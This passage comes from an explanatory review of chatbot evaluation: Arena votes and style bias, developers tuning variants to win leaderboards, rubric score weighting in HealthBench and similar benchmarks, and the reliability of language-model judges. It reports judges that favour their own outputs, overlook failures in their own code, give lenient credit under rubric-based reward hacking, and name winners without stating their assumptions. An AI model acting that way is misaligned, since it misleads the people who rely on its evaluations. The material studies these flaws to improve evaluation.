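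The categories are still useful for deciding what to investigate. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked models using only the votes labelled with conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the overall leader, came third. An evaluator could also turn the categories into rubric criteria and have judges check responses against them directly.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, avoided the problem of hindsight by scoring the answers before bringing in the votes. They had language models score answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Arena on 12 attributes, then trained a program to predict the votes from the scores. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors. They defined plausibility as whether an explanation seems believable "regardless of truth", so even on questions with right answers,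 seeming believable helped predict which answer won.

### What people say they value

Asking voters what they care about would be much simpler. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how much an auditor could learn that way. They used a public data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first stated how important qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety were to them. The participants then talked to chatbots and rated up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. These ratings are not votes, but they allow the same kind of comparison between answers.

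Length, which was not in the survey, had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9, and phrases expressing caution with almost none, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They measured each quality with a feature of the text and, on average, found no detectable link, partly because some of the measures were poor. For example, they measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words, but this count had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. Answer length was more clearly related. When the researchers instead used other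 participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who ranked a quality highly gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it.

A coefficient near zero for "factuality" may mean that people don't reward facts, or that the analyst measured something other than factuality. Nobody in this study checked the answers for accuracy, so it can't show whether the longer ones were as factual as they were judged to be.

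Stated priorities were almost useless for predicting which answer someone would prefer. A program with no information about the participant ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly, and adding the stated priorities never detectably improved this. Specific requests were a little more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but adding such feedback to the program improved its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, which is too few to estimate one person's tastes well.

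### Why a coefficient is not a cause

In the rice example, Answer A is long partly because it explains the toxin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation often makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Adjusting for length can therefore take away credit for substance. If two features nearly always appear together, even a large number of votes won't show which one the voters cared about.

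When a feature that affects votes isn't measured, its effect is counted as part of the model's strength. When Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and tone to Arena's style adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Before this change, an auditor reading the style-adjusted leaderboard would have mistaken the benefit of a cheerful tone for some deeper quality. Some influences aren't in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, which an auditor couldn't reconstruct from saved answers.

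To learn whether a feature causes wins, researchers have to change only that feature. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, did this with "echo", a fault in which a model repeats itself after its final answer instead of stopping. They added repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and used OpenAI's o3 model as the judge. Adding repetition to answer A cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to B raised A's chance to 81%. When exactly one of the answers was correct, repetition made no clear difference. Researchers have also manipulated length in an experiment with lawyers. Such experiments are rare, and each covers only the feature and judges it used.

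### How shallow votes can produce a correct ranking

The echo experiment was part of a larger test whose main result is the best evidence for pairwise votes. Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with known answers, covering science, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the answers in pairs without seeing the answer key. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 10 to 27 models to gpt-oss-20b's choices and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

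The reported rank correlation was above 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. On four benchmarks, only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 20% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself, so it is surprising that the ranking was this accurate. When the same judge marked single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing them, 38% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When the judge was good at the task, comparing answers and marking them individually worked about equally well.

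Yet in about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge couldn't have chosen between those on correctness. An invented case shows why the ranking can survive this. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 50%, independently of each other:

- On 35% of questions only A is right.
- On 15% only B is right.
- On the other 50% they are both right or both wrong.

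If the judge always picks the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise chooses at random, A wins 60% of the votes. Half the votes don't depend on correctness, but they split evenly on average. A bias towards B's style would change the order only if B won more than 70% of the questions that both get right or both get wrong.

The margin is much thinner when two models have similar accuracy. If B answers 68% correctly instead of 50%, it needs to win only about 52% of the level questions to overtake A. A slight advantage in style can therefore decide the order of two neighbours on a leaderboard without changing the broad ranking. This fits the finding that adjusting for style and for favouritism towards the judge's own model family barely changed the rankings. Remeli and Hardt kept only models that differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy, but found that this had little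 effect on the correlation.

Surface features can even help preference votes identify the more accurate model. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct, so a judge who disliked repetition tended to favour that model. A ranking based only on comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong still had just 16% of the pairs out of order.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to Arena. The judges were language models instructed to pick the answer they were more confident was correct, while a visitor to Arena can vote for whichever answer is more pleasant to read. A legal memo or a message to an anxious patient has no answer key, so nobody can run the comparison that made this study convincing. An evaluator could mix in some questions with known answers, but good results on those wouldn't show that the votes track quality on the rest. Remeli and Hardt leave the question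 open for tasks without an answer key, and they didn't test models that a developer had tuned to win comparisons.

### When developers aim for the votes

Meta provided an example of such tuning in April 2025. Its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison quotes, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different model. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

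LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies. Meta answered that it was experimenting with different versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental".

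People did prefer those answers, and the votes may have been sincere, but anyone who used the score to choose the released model was relying on a different model's result. Style also helps identify good models only as long as good models tend to have it. Tuning for votes weakens that link, because a developer can make a model's answers longer and more cheerful without making them more accurate.

A developer can move in the same direction without training for votes, by testing many variants and publishing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Some of the paper's authors had themselves submitted models to Arena for the AI company Cohere. The best score in a batch is too high on average, because the winner is chosen partly by luck with voters. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies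 of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but publishing the better of two noisy scores still raises the published score by about 6 points on average when the intervals extend 20 points either side. The two sides disagree about how large the gain is. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points. In LMArena's own simulation, which used identical variants, the gain was about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

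Much of the difference comes from what each side counted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated variants whose true scores differed. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that this approach combines luck with the gain from choosing a better model, a choice benchmarks are supposed to help with. LMArena is right to separate the two, and its estimate of the luck is more relevant. But "better" here means better at winning Arena votes. If those votes partly reward length and tone, a developer who picks the best of 27 variants is also selecting for length and tone, and new votes will confirm the choice.

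Access to Arena's data may have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data did little for other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have climbed the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style comparisons without improving as much at other tasks.

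LMArena also said that any developer may test several variants before release, and promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stays until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. Those votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but a variant chosen for its style will keep its advantage.

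## How rubric scores are built and what happens when criteria conflict

The author of a rubric decides in advance how much each criterion counts by assigning it points, whereas analysts need thousands of votes to estimate how much voters reward length or a cheerful tone. When each answer is better on some criteria, those points determine which one wins, so readers need to know how the evaluator calculated a rubric score to interpret it.

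### From written criteria to a total

The rice rubric only awarded points, but many AI rubrics also have criteria with negative points, for content an answer should avoid. The evaluator adds up the points and divides by the most an answer could earn. In the usual formula, as Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, present it:

score = (points of all criteria met) / (all positive points available)

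An answer "meets" a negative criterion when it contains the fault described, which lowers the numerator. The denominator excludes negative points, so an answer with every desirable feature and no faults scores 1. The formula assumes that each criterion contributes independently of the others.

OpenAI's medical test HealthBench uses this formula. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench's conversations came largely from language models and that 262 physicians wrote the criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends taking a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after missing one.

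HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. It also sorts its criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. An evaluator can therefore report a score for each theme and each axis.

In one example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant gives detailed treatment advice but doesn't tell the clinician to call for help.

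| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific doses | +8 | no | 0 |

The points add up to −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which the scoring procedure raises to 0. If the answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. The first two criteria describe the same omission, so it counts twice.

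A similar omission lowers the score less in another of their examples. A clinician asks about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level keeps dropping, and the assistant again fails to refer the patient for emergency care. The answer scores 0.5 because it meets one of two criteria worth 5 points each, the one on relevance. Someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that the second answer was much safer.

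HealthBench scores each answer as a fraction of the points available for that question, then averages the fractions. A criterion's weight in the final average therefore also depends on the total points available for its question. A 5-point criterion decides half the score on a question with 10 available points, but a twentieth on a question with 100.

The order of steps in the calculation also affects the final score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each answer's negative score to zero before averaging. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, average the scores first and then limit the average to between 0 and 100%. If one answer scores −0.5 and another scores 1, the first procedure gives an average of 0.5 and the second gives 0.25.

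Evaluators also need to decide how to score criteria that the judge can't assess. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces an open-source program of the same name for running rubric evaluations. The program lets the judge return a "cannot assess" verdict, and the evaluator can then drop the criterion from the calculation, give it no credit, or give it partial credit. Dropping it makes the remaining criteria count for more.

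### What a breakdown shows that a total hides

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 of the benchmark's questions to Google. The language model GPT-4.1 checked the 3,474 usable overviews against 41,180 criteria. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but scores varied widely across the benchmark's axes.

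| Axis | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Instruction following | 32.4% |
| Context awareness | 32.3% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |

A total of 38.2% does not mean that most of what the overviews stated was wrong. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% were for errors. Part of the shortfall reflects their format, since the overviews averaged 283 words and HealthBench was designed for somewhat longer chatbot answers. Length can affect rubric scores as well as votes. HealthBench Professional, a related test with 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

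A more serious problem is that the total also hides contradictions between criteria, which an auditor can find only by looking at the verdict on each criterion. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. The overviews did much better on a general criterion, "no factually incorrect information", which 93.4% of the 861 overviews it applied to passed. But 28% of the overviews that passed contained a claim the physicians had specifically warned against.

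The breakdown can also help explain why overviews earned 76.7% of the combined accuracy and completeness points on questions with two or three criteria, but 35.7% on questions with eight or more. In the short rubrics, 57% of the relevant criteria were general ones that physicians had agreed on for many conversations, compared with 9% in the long rubrics. Overviews met 91% of the general criteria and 43% of those written for a particular question. This difference in the mix of criteria may explain much of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the shorter rubrics belonged to easier medical questions.

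### Using criterion verdicts to repair a system

A developer can act on a list of failed criteria more easily than on a low total. Rao and Callison-Burch demonstrated this with an agent that used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write peer reviews of ten scientific papers. They graded the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, including a penalty for misrepresenting the paper.

With a vague one-line instruction, the agent scored 0.47. Another model then rewrote the agent's instructions once, using a list of the criteria that the reviews had failed, and the agent scored 0.85. The agent scored 0.82 with instructions written by an expert, but ten papers are too few to show which set was better.

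The same rubric provided both the feedback and the final score, so the gain shows that the agent got better at meeting those ten criteria. It may not have become a better reviewer in other ways, and some of its factual errors remained. The gain was smaller when a different model graded newly written reviews, with the score rising from 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the expert's instructions. The main comparisons were with the vague and expert instructions, so they don't show how much worse a revision based only on an overall score would have been.

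### Choosing weights, limits and vetoes

Many evaluators give every criterion the same weight, which lets several minor qualities outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer to a question about the capital of France, Paris, loses to a wrong answer that has a heading and a friendly closing. If those two features and correctness were the only criteria, the wrong answer would score 0.67 and the correct one 0.33.

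One method has a language model choose the more important criterion in every pair. If the model chooses the same criterion whichever is listed first, the target weight for that criterion is a fixed multiple of the other's. A matrix calculation then finds weights that fit these ratios as a whole. On six benchmarks, the method chose the preferred answer more often than equal weights did.

The language model decides which criteria matter more, but the researchers also make a value choice when they set the multiple, because it determines how many minor qualities can make up for a wrong answer. In the simplified Paris example, suppose the model ranks correctness above the other two criteria and treats those two as equally important. With a multiple of 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With a multiple of 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the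 two answers tie.

Raising the weight of a critical criterion can't guarantee that the top-scoring answer meets it. Suppose safety has 30% of the weight. An answer that is perfect except for a zero on safety scores 0.7 and beats an answer that scores 0.6 on every criterion. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that such a pair exists for any weighted average that gives every criterion some weight. The paper recommends checking the critical requirement first and using the average only to rank the systems that pass.

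Some medical evaluations keep good marks on other criteria from hiding a critical failure. In *GAPS* (2025), a single critical error sets an answer's score to zero. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately.

ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of a case's 30 equally weighted criteria. Each criterion met from the tenth on adds 1/21 of the full score. Zheng and colleagues chose ten because physicians' answers met an average of 10.19 criteria. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule.

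The minimum gives no credit for thin answers, but it can also give uneven models higher scores. A model that meets 15 criteria on each of two cases scores 29%, while one that meets 5 on the first and 25 on the second scores 38%, although both meet half the criteria. A hospital that cares most about the worst answer might want a rule that favors consistency instead.

Rules like these are easier to check when the evaluator fixes them before seeing any answers. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, use a language model to translate a rubric into a fixed sequence of calculations. For example, the sequence might combine the scores for factuality and completeness, then cap the result if a safety criterion fails. Ordinary software runs the sequence and records every step, so an auditor can repeat the calculation from the criterion verdicts. The software checks that the sequence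 will run, but it can't check that the translation matches what the rubric's author meant.

### When exact verdicts leave the winner open

Many rubrics list criteria without weights or a trade-off rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a rubric may not determine a winner even if every criterion is judged correctly. In its example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and notes that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

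| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under Weighting 1, and B wins by the same margin under Weighting 2. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so it gives no grounds for choosing either answer.

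Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. For each criterion *k*, let *x*ₖ be A's result minus B's, which is 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. If *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight, the difference between the two scores is:

*D* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The evaluator finds the smallest and largest values of *D* across all weightings the rubric permits. If both are above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if both are below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric doesn't support a winner. If the travel rubric permits every weighting between the two in the table, *D* ranges from −0.40 to +0.40. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when an evaluator names a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption this requires.

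An evaluator doesn't always need exact weights to settle a comparison. In the rice example, A met both accuracy criteria and B met both presentation criteria. If the food-safety adviser says only that accuracy should get between 55% and 80% of the total weight, A's lead ranges from 0.10 to 0.60, so A wins whatever the exact figure. If she permits anything from 45% to 80%, A's lead could be as low as −0.10, so the rubric no longer determines a winner.

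When a rubric has no weights, Pan and colleagues apply a strict rule that economists call Pareto dominance. The winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is safe as long as every criterion matters. Neither the travel question nor the rice question has a winner under this rule.

### Whether language-model judges respect the limits

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether language models name winners that a rubric doesn't support. It consists of pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program determines how each pair compares on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word.

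In the main experiment, the judges saw only the five results for each pair, not the answers. Each result showed whether the criterion favoured A, B or neither. The instructions set out the strict rule, required the judges to label conflicts "underdetermined", and prohibited inventing weights or going by the majority of criteria.

Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, gave the right verdict for all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 pairs that were equal on every criterion. But each model also named a winner in some of the 1,345 pairs whose criteria conflicted, ranging from 9% of them for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

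Some of these choices depended only on which answer was labelled A. The researchers therefore swapped the labels and looked for cases where a model chose the same answer both times. In all 577 such cases, the chosen answer had won on more criteria. The models' stable choices thus matched the majority rule that the instructions prohibited. That rule gives every criterion equal weight, so including a required word would count as much as being correct.

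Switching on reasoning almost eliminated this failure. In a further test that covered every possible pattern of results, three models with reasoning on named unsupported winners in 2 of 9,720 judgments. An evaluator who has stated a trade-off rule can therefore get a judge to follow it, or have ordinary software apply it to the verdicts.

Better reasoning doesn't help when the rubric has no trade-off rule. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. With the strict rule in its instructions, the model named no winners. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of these judgments (29.8% of all 400) it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required response format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. But in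 all 176 cases, the model's own verdicts on the criteria conflicted. An auditor can't challenge an assumption such as "completeness matters more than brevity" unless the model states it.

A stated rule also can't correct the verdicts it is applied to. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people agreed on the verdict for every criterion and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol was told to use the strict rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly, but its criterion verdicts differed from the people's and contained no conflict.

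### How often people's criteria conflict

TradeoffBench contains many conflicts by design, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice. Pan and colleagues therefore applied the strict rule to 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, whose participants had chosen a winner on each of four criteria and overall. The rule decided 78% of the comparisons. Among those where the participant had also named an overall winner, the rule picked a different one only 0.9% of the time.

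To decide more comparisons, an evaluator has to add an assumption. Pan and colleagues tried allowing each criterion between 20% and 40% of the weight. Three criteria then always outweigh one, because they have at least 60% of the weight. When two criteria oppose one and the fourth is tied, each side can have 40%, so the assumption doesn't decide these cases. It settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. Pan and colleagues also tested simple majority counting, which decides the two-against-one cases too. Subtracting their counts gives the figures for those cases in the last row.

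| How the participant's criteria divided | Comparisons | Overall choice went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| All on one side, or tied | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,222 | 13.1% |

The percentages exclude overall ties. Counting criteria becomes less reliable as they divide more evenly between the models. In the last group, about one participant in eight preferred the model that had won on only one criterion, while counting would have picked the other model. This suggests that the one criterion mattered more to them than the other two combined.

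These data can show how often a trade-off rule matches people's choices, but not which rule an evaluator should adopt. Pan and colleagues also tested a version that let trust, ethics and safety carry up to 55% of the weight. The other three criteria could then no longer outweigh safety, and 238 comparisons became undecided again. The disagreement rate was 0.92%, compared with 0.97% for the version that treated all criteria alike. Such a small difference is a weak reason to choose either rule. The choice depends on whether an advantage in safety should be able to block a win on the other three criteria.

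### Whose criterion scores?

HUMAINE's low rate of disagreement came from comparing each person's overall choices with that same person's criterion judgments. In a real evaluation, one person or model usually fills in the rubric and other people rely on the result. Pan and colleagues studied this difference with MultiPref, a public data set in which four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and chose an overall winner.

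They applied the strict rule to each rater's own criterion scores, then to the average scores of the other three raters, and compared both results with the rater's overall choice. On the 2,707 decisions that allowed a direct comparison, the rule contradicted that choice 0.6% of the time with the rater's own scores and 28.8% of the time with the others' average scores. Averaging didn't cause the difference, since the rate was 29.9% with a single other rater's scores, on a slightly smaller set of decisions.

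One explanation is that raters notice different things in the same answer. A rater who knows a claim is false will mark the answer down on truthfulness, while another may not notice the error. People may also disagree about what counts as helpful. If so, criterion scores partly depend on who gave them, and even a perfect rule for weighing the criteria can't derive one person's overall judgment from another person's scores.

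Raters may also choose a favourite first and then adjust the criterion scores to fit. This is the halo effect, and broad criteria such as "helpful" make it easier. Dhole and colleagues cite Popham's point that vague criteria can lead raters to rely on overall impressions. If they did, the 0.6% isn't evidence that the rule works, because the same impression produced both the criterion scores and the overall choice.

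The published counts fit either explanation. Raters named an overall winner in 3,515 decisions, and in 92% of them their criterion scores favoured that winner without conflict. Good answers may tend to be good in several ways. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so such a high share makes it plausible that raters adjusted some judgements to make them agree.

Evaluators could test whether raters adjust their criterion scores to fit an overall impression by collecting the scores and the overall choice on different days. If raters do adjust them, the 0.6% should rise once they have forgotten their earlier choice. Evaluators could also measure how often two raters disagree about the overall winner. If they disagree about 29% of the time, the criterion scores may add little to a plain vote.

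Both explanations matter less for narrow criteria. A judge can check whether an answer mentions fluid resuscitation without forming an opinion of the whole answer, and two judges who disagree can point to the text.

### What an evaluator has to publish

If an evaluator reports only that the first travel answer won by 0.70 to 0.30, readers can't tell that the result reflects a preference for more options over a short recommendation. When evaluators don't report the weights, a rubric total hides value choices much as a vote does. It may even be more misleading, because readers can take the decimals and the word "rubric" as signs that someone settled those choices openly.

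To avoid this, an evaluator has to publish:

- every criterion with its points, and the reasons for the points
- the full calculation, including penalties, limits, averaging and the treatment of criteria that the judge couldn't assess
- any veto, minimum or order of priority, fixed before the judge sees the answers
- the criterion verdicts for each answer, and who or what gave them
- the comparisons that have no winner without the chosen weights

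Publishing the calculation behind a rubric score makes mistakes easier to find. Dhole and colleagues had language models turn rubrics into short programs. They found that one program set the maximum for accuracy at 20 points although its parts added up to only 19, which anyone can see by reading the code.

When a paper explains its rubric weights, readers can dispute its reasons. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests how language models assess cancer treatments, gives the largest weight, 0.30, to whether a model approves unsupported treatments, because such approvals could directly harm patients. A doctor who worries more about models rejecting sound treatments can challenge that reasoning.

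Evaluators should also report how the result changes under other weights. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, moving each weight up or down by 0.05 left the ranking unchanged. In the health-checkup evaluation, one system's lead was 0.103 with the chosen weights and 0.109 with equal ones, but the chosen weights were already nearly equal. Such checks show that a result doesn't depend on the exact weights, but they don't cover people with very different priorities. Both weightings in the travel example are reasonable, yet they differ by 0.20 on every criterion, four times the change that *OpenMTB-Audit* tested.

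## Whether rubric scores measure what the criteria say

If the judge of the rice answers marks "correct on whether reheating helps" as met because an answer sounds authoritative, the table will still show four points for accuracy. An evaluator has to test both the judge and the list of criteria to find out whether a criterion's score measures what the criterion describes.

### Judges that overlook the answer

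If a verdict depends on the answer, it should be hard to predict without reading the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Four small models answered HealthBench's medical questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged the answers. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always guessing the more common verdict would give 0.5.

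A perfect judge could produce the same result, though. Few small models will give the right dose of an uncommon drug, and most will be polite, so anyone who reads those two criteria can guess the verdicts. The classifier may have learned which criteria are difficult, which would not be a flaw in the judge.

To rule this out, Bagaria and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote two answers to each of 500 questions, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge then checked both answers against the criterion.

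| Judge's verdicts on the two answers | Share of 493 valid pairs | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both the wrong way round | 17.8% | 25% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% | 25% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge was only somewhat better than a coin. Mistral-7B may have written some flawed pairs, although the researchers inspected them by hand.

They also kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The verdict flipped as expected in 16.8% of pairs with answers from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with answers from Meta's Llama. These figures are harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics states neither that they treat viral infections nor that they don't. The judge returned "not met" for both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs,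 and some of those verdicts may have been right.

Stronger judges do much better than this one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% of the medical criteria. Almost all its errors were in giving credit that the majority refused, which it did in 37% of its verdicts.

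Even recent models can misapply a criterion that contains "not". Before their main experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested their judges on invented answers. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information, so they wrote an answer that contained only such requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then returned "met". GPT-6 Luna also returned "met", without an explanation. Someone who kept only the verdicts would have no sign of the error.

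### Criteria that affect each other

A judge that reads the answer carefully may still fail to score each criterion separately. High correlations between criterion scores don't prove this, since a well-organised essay is often well argued too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve language models score student essays on several traits. It used a statistical model to remove the part of each score attributable to the essay's general quality, then correlated what was left. Any remaining correlation suggests a halo effect.

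The models' corrected correlations averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, while those of trained human raters ranged from almost zero to about 0.26. The typical model therefore showed about as much spillover in its scores as the worst human raters. Without the correction, the models' correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, which would have made the problem look far larger.

Many evaluators ask the judge about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does, so that one verdict can't influence the next. But the judge reads the whole answer each time, so every verdict can still reflect the same impression of it.

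Judging ten criteria separately takes ten requests, so evaluators are tempted to submit the full list at once. But the verdict on one criterion can then change with the other criteria on the list, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together. Only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts, which is about what scattered changes at that rate would produce with around nine criteria per answer. Random variation can't explain most of the changes, since each model tested gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request.

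An evaluator can detect interference by holding the answer and one criterion fixed and varying the rest of the list. The paper sets out four ways to do so:

- judge the criterion alone, then with the full list
- compare a short list with a longer one that contains it
- shuffle the order
- add criteria from an unrelated conversation

The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdicts on a full list as they gave on single criteria. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers with fully matching verdicts rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench. This training makes a judge consistent with itself, so if it misreads a criterion when it grades that criterion alone, it will learn to misread it in a list as well.

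### Judges that favour their own outputs

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own outputs even when it scores narrow criteria. They used criteria that software can check, such as "no commas" or whether a program passes a particular test. When an output had failed a criterion, they measured how often the judge passed it anyway. They then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models.

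On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code. It judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so this is a ratio of small error rates. The ratio is also partly due to a strong model's mistakes being harder to spot. Among outputs of similar difficulty, it fell to about 14 for the harder ones and 7 for easier ones, and the difference disappeared for the easiest. On the instruction-following tests, 11 of 12 judges favored their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

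HealthBench has no software check for its verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. After they allowed for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11. Llama models showed no such preference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and stronger on criteria that subtract points.

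Self-preference was much more severe when the same models compared two answers and picked a winner than when they scored answers against a rubric, perhaps because a direct comparison makes it easier for a model to recognise its own text. Asking about criteria one at a time, the usual remedy for interference, produced slightly more self-preference than asking about them all together. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

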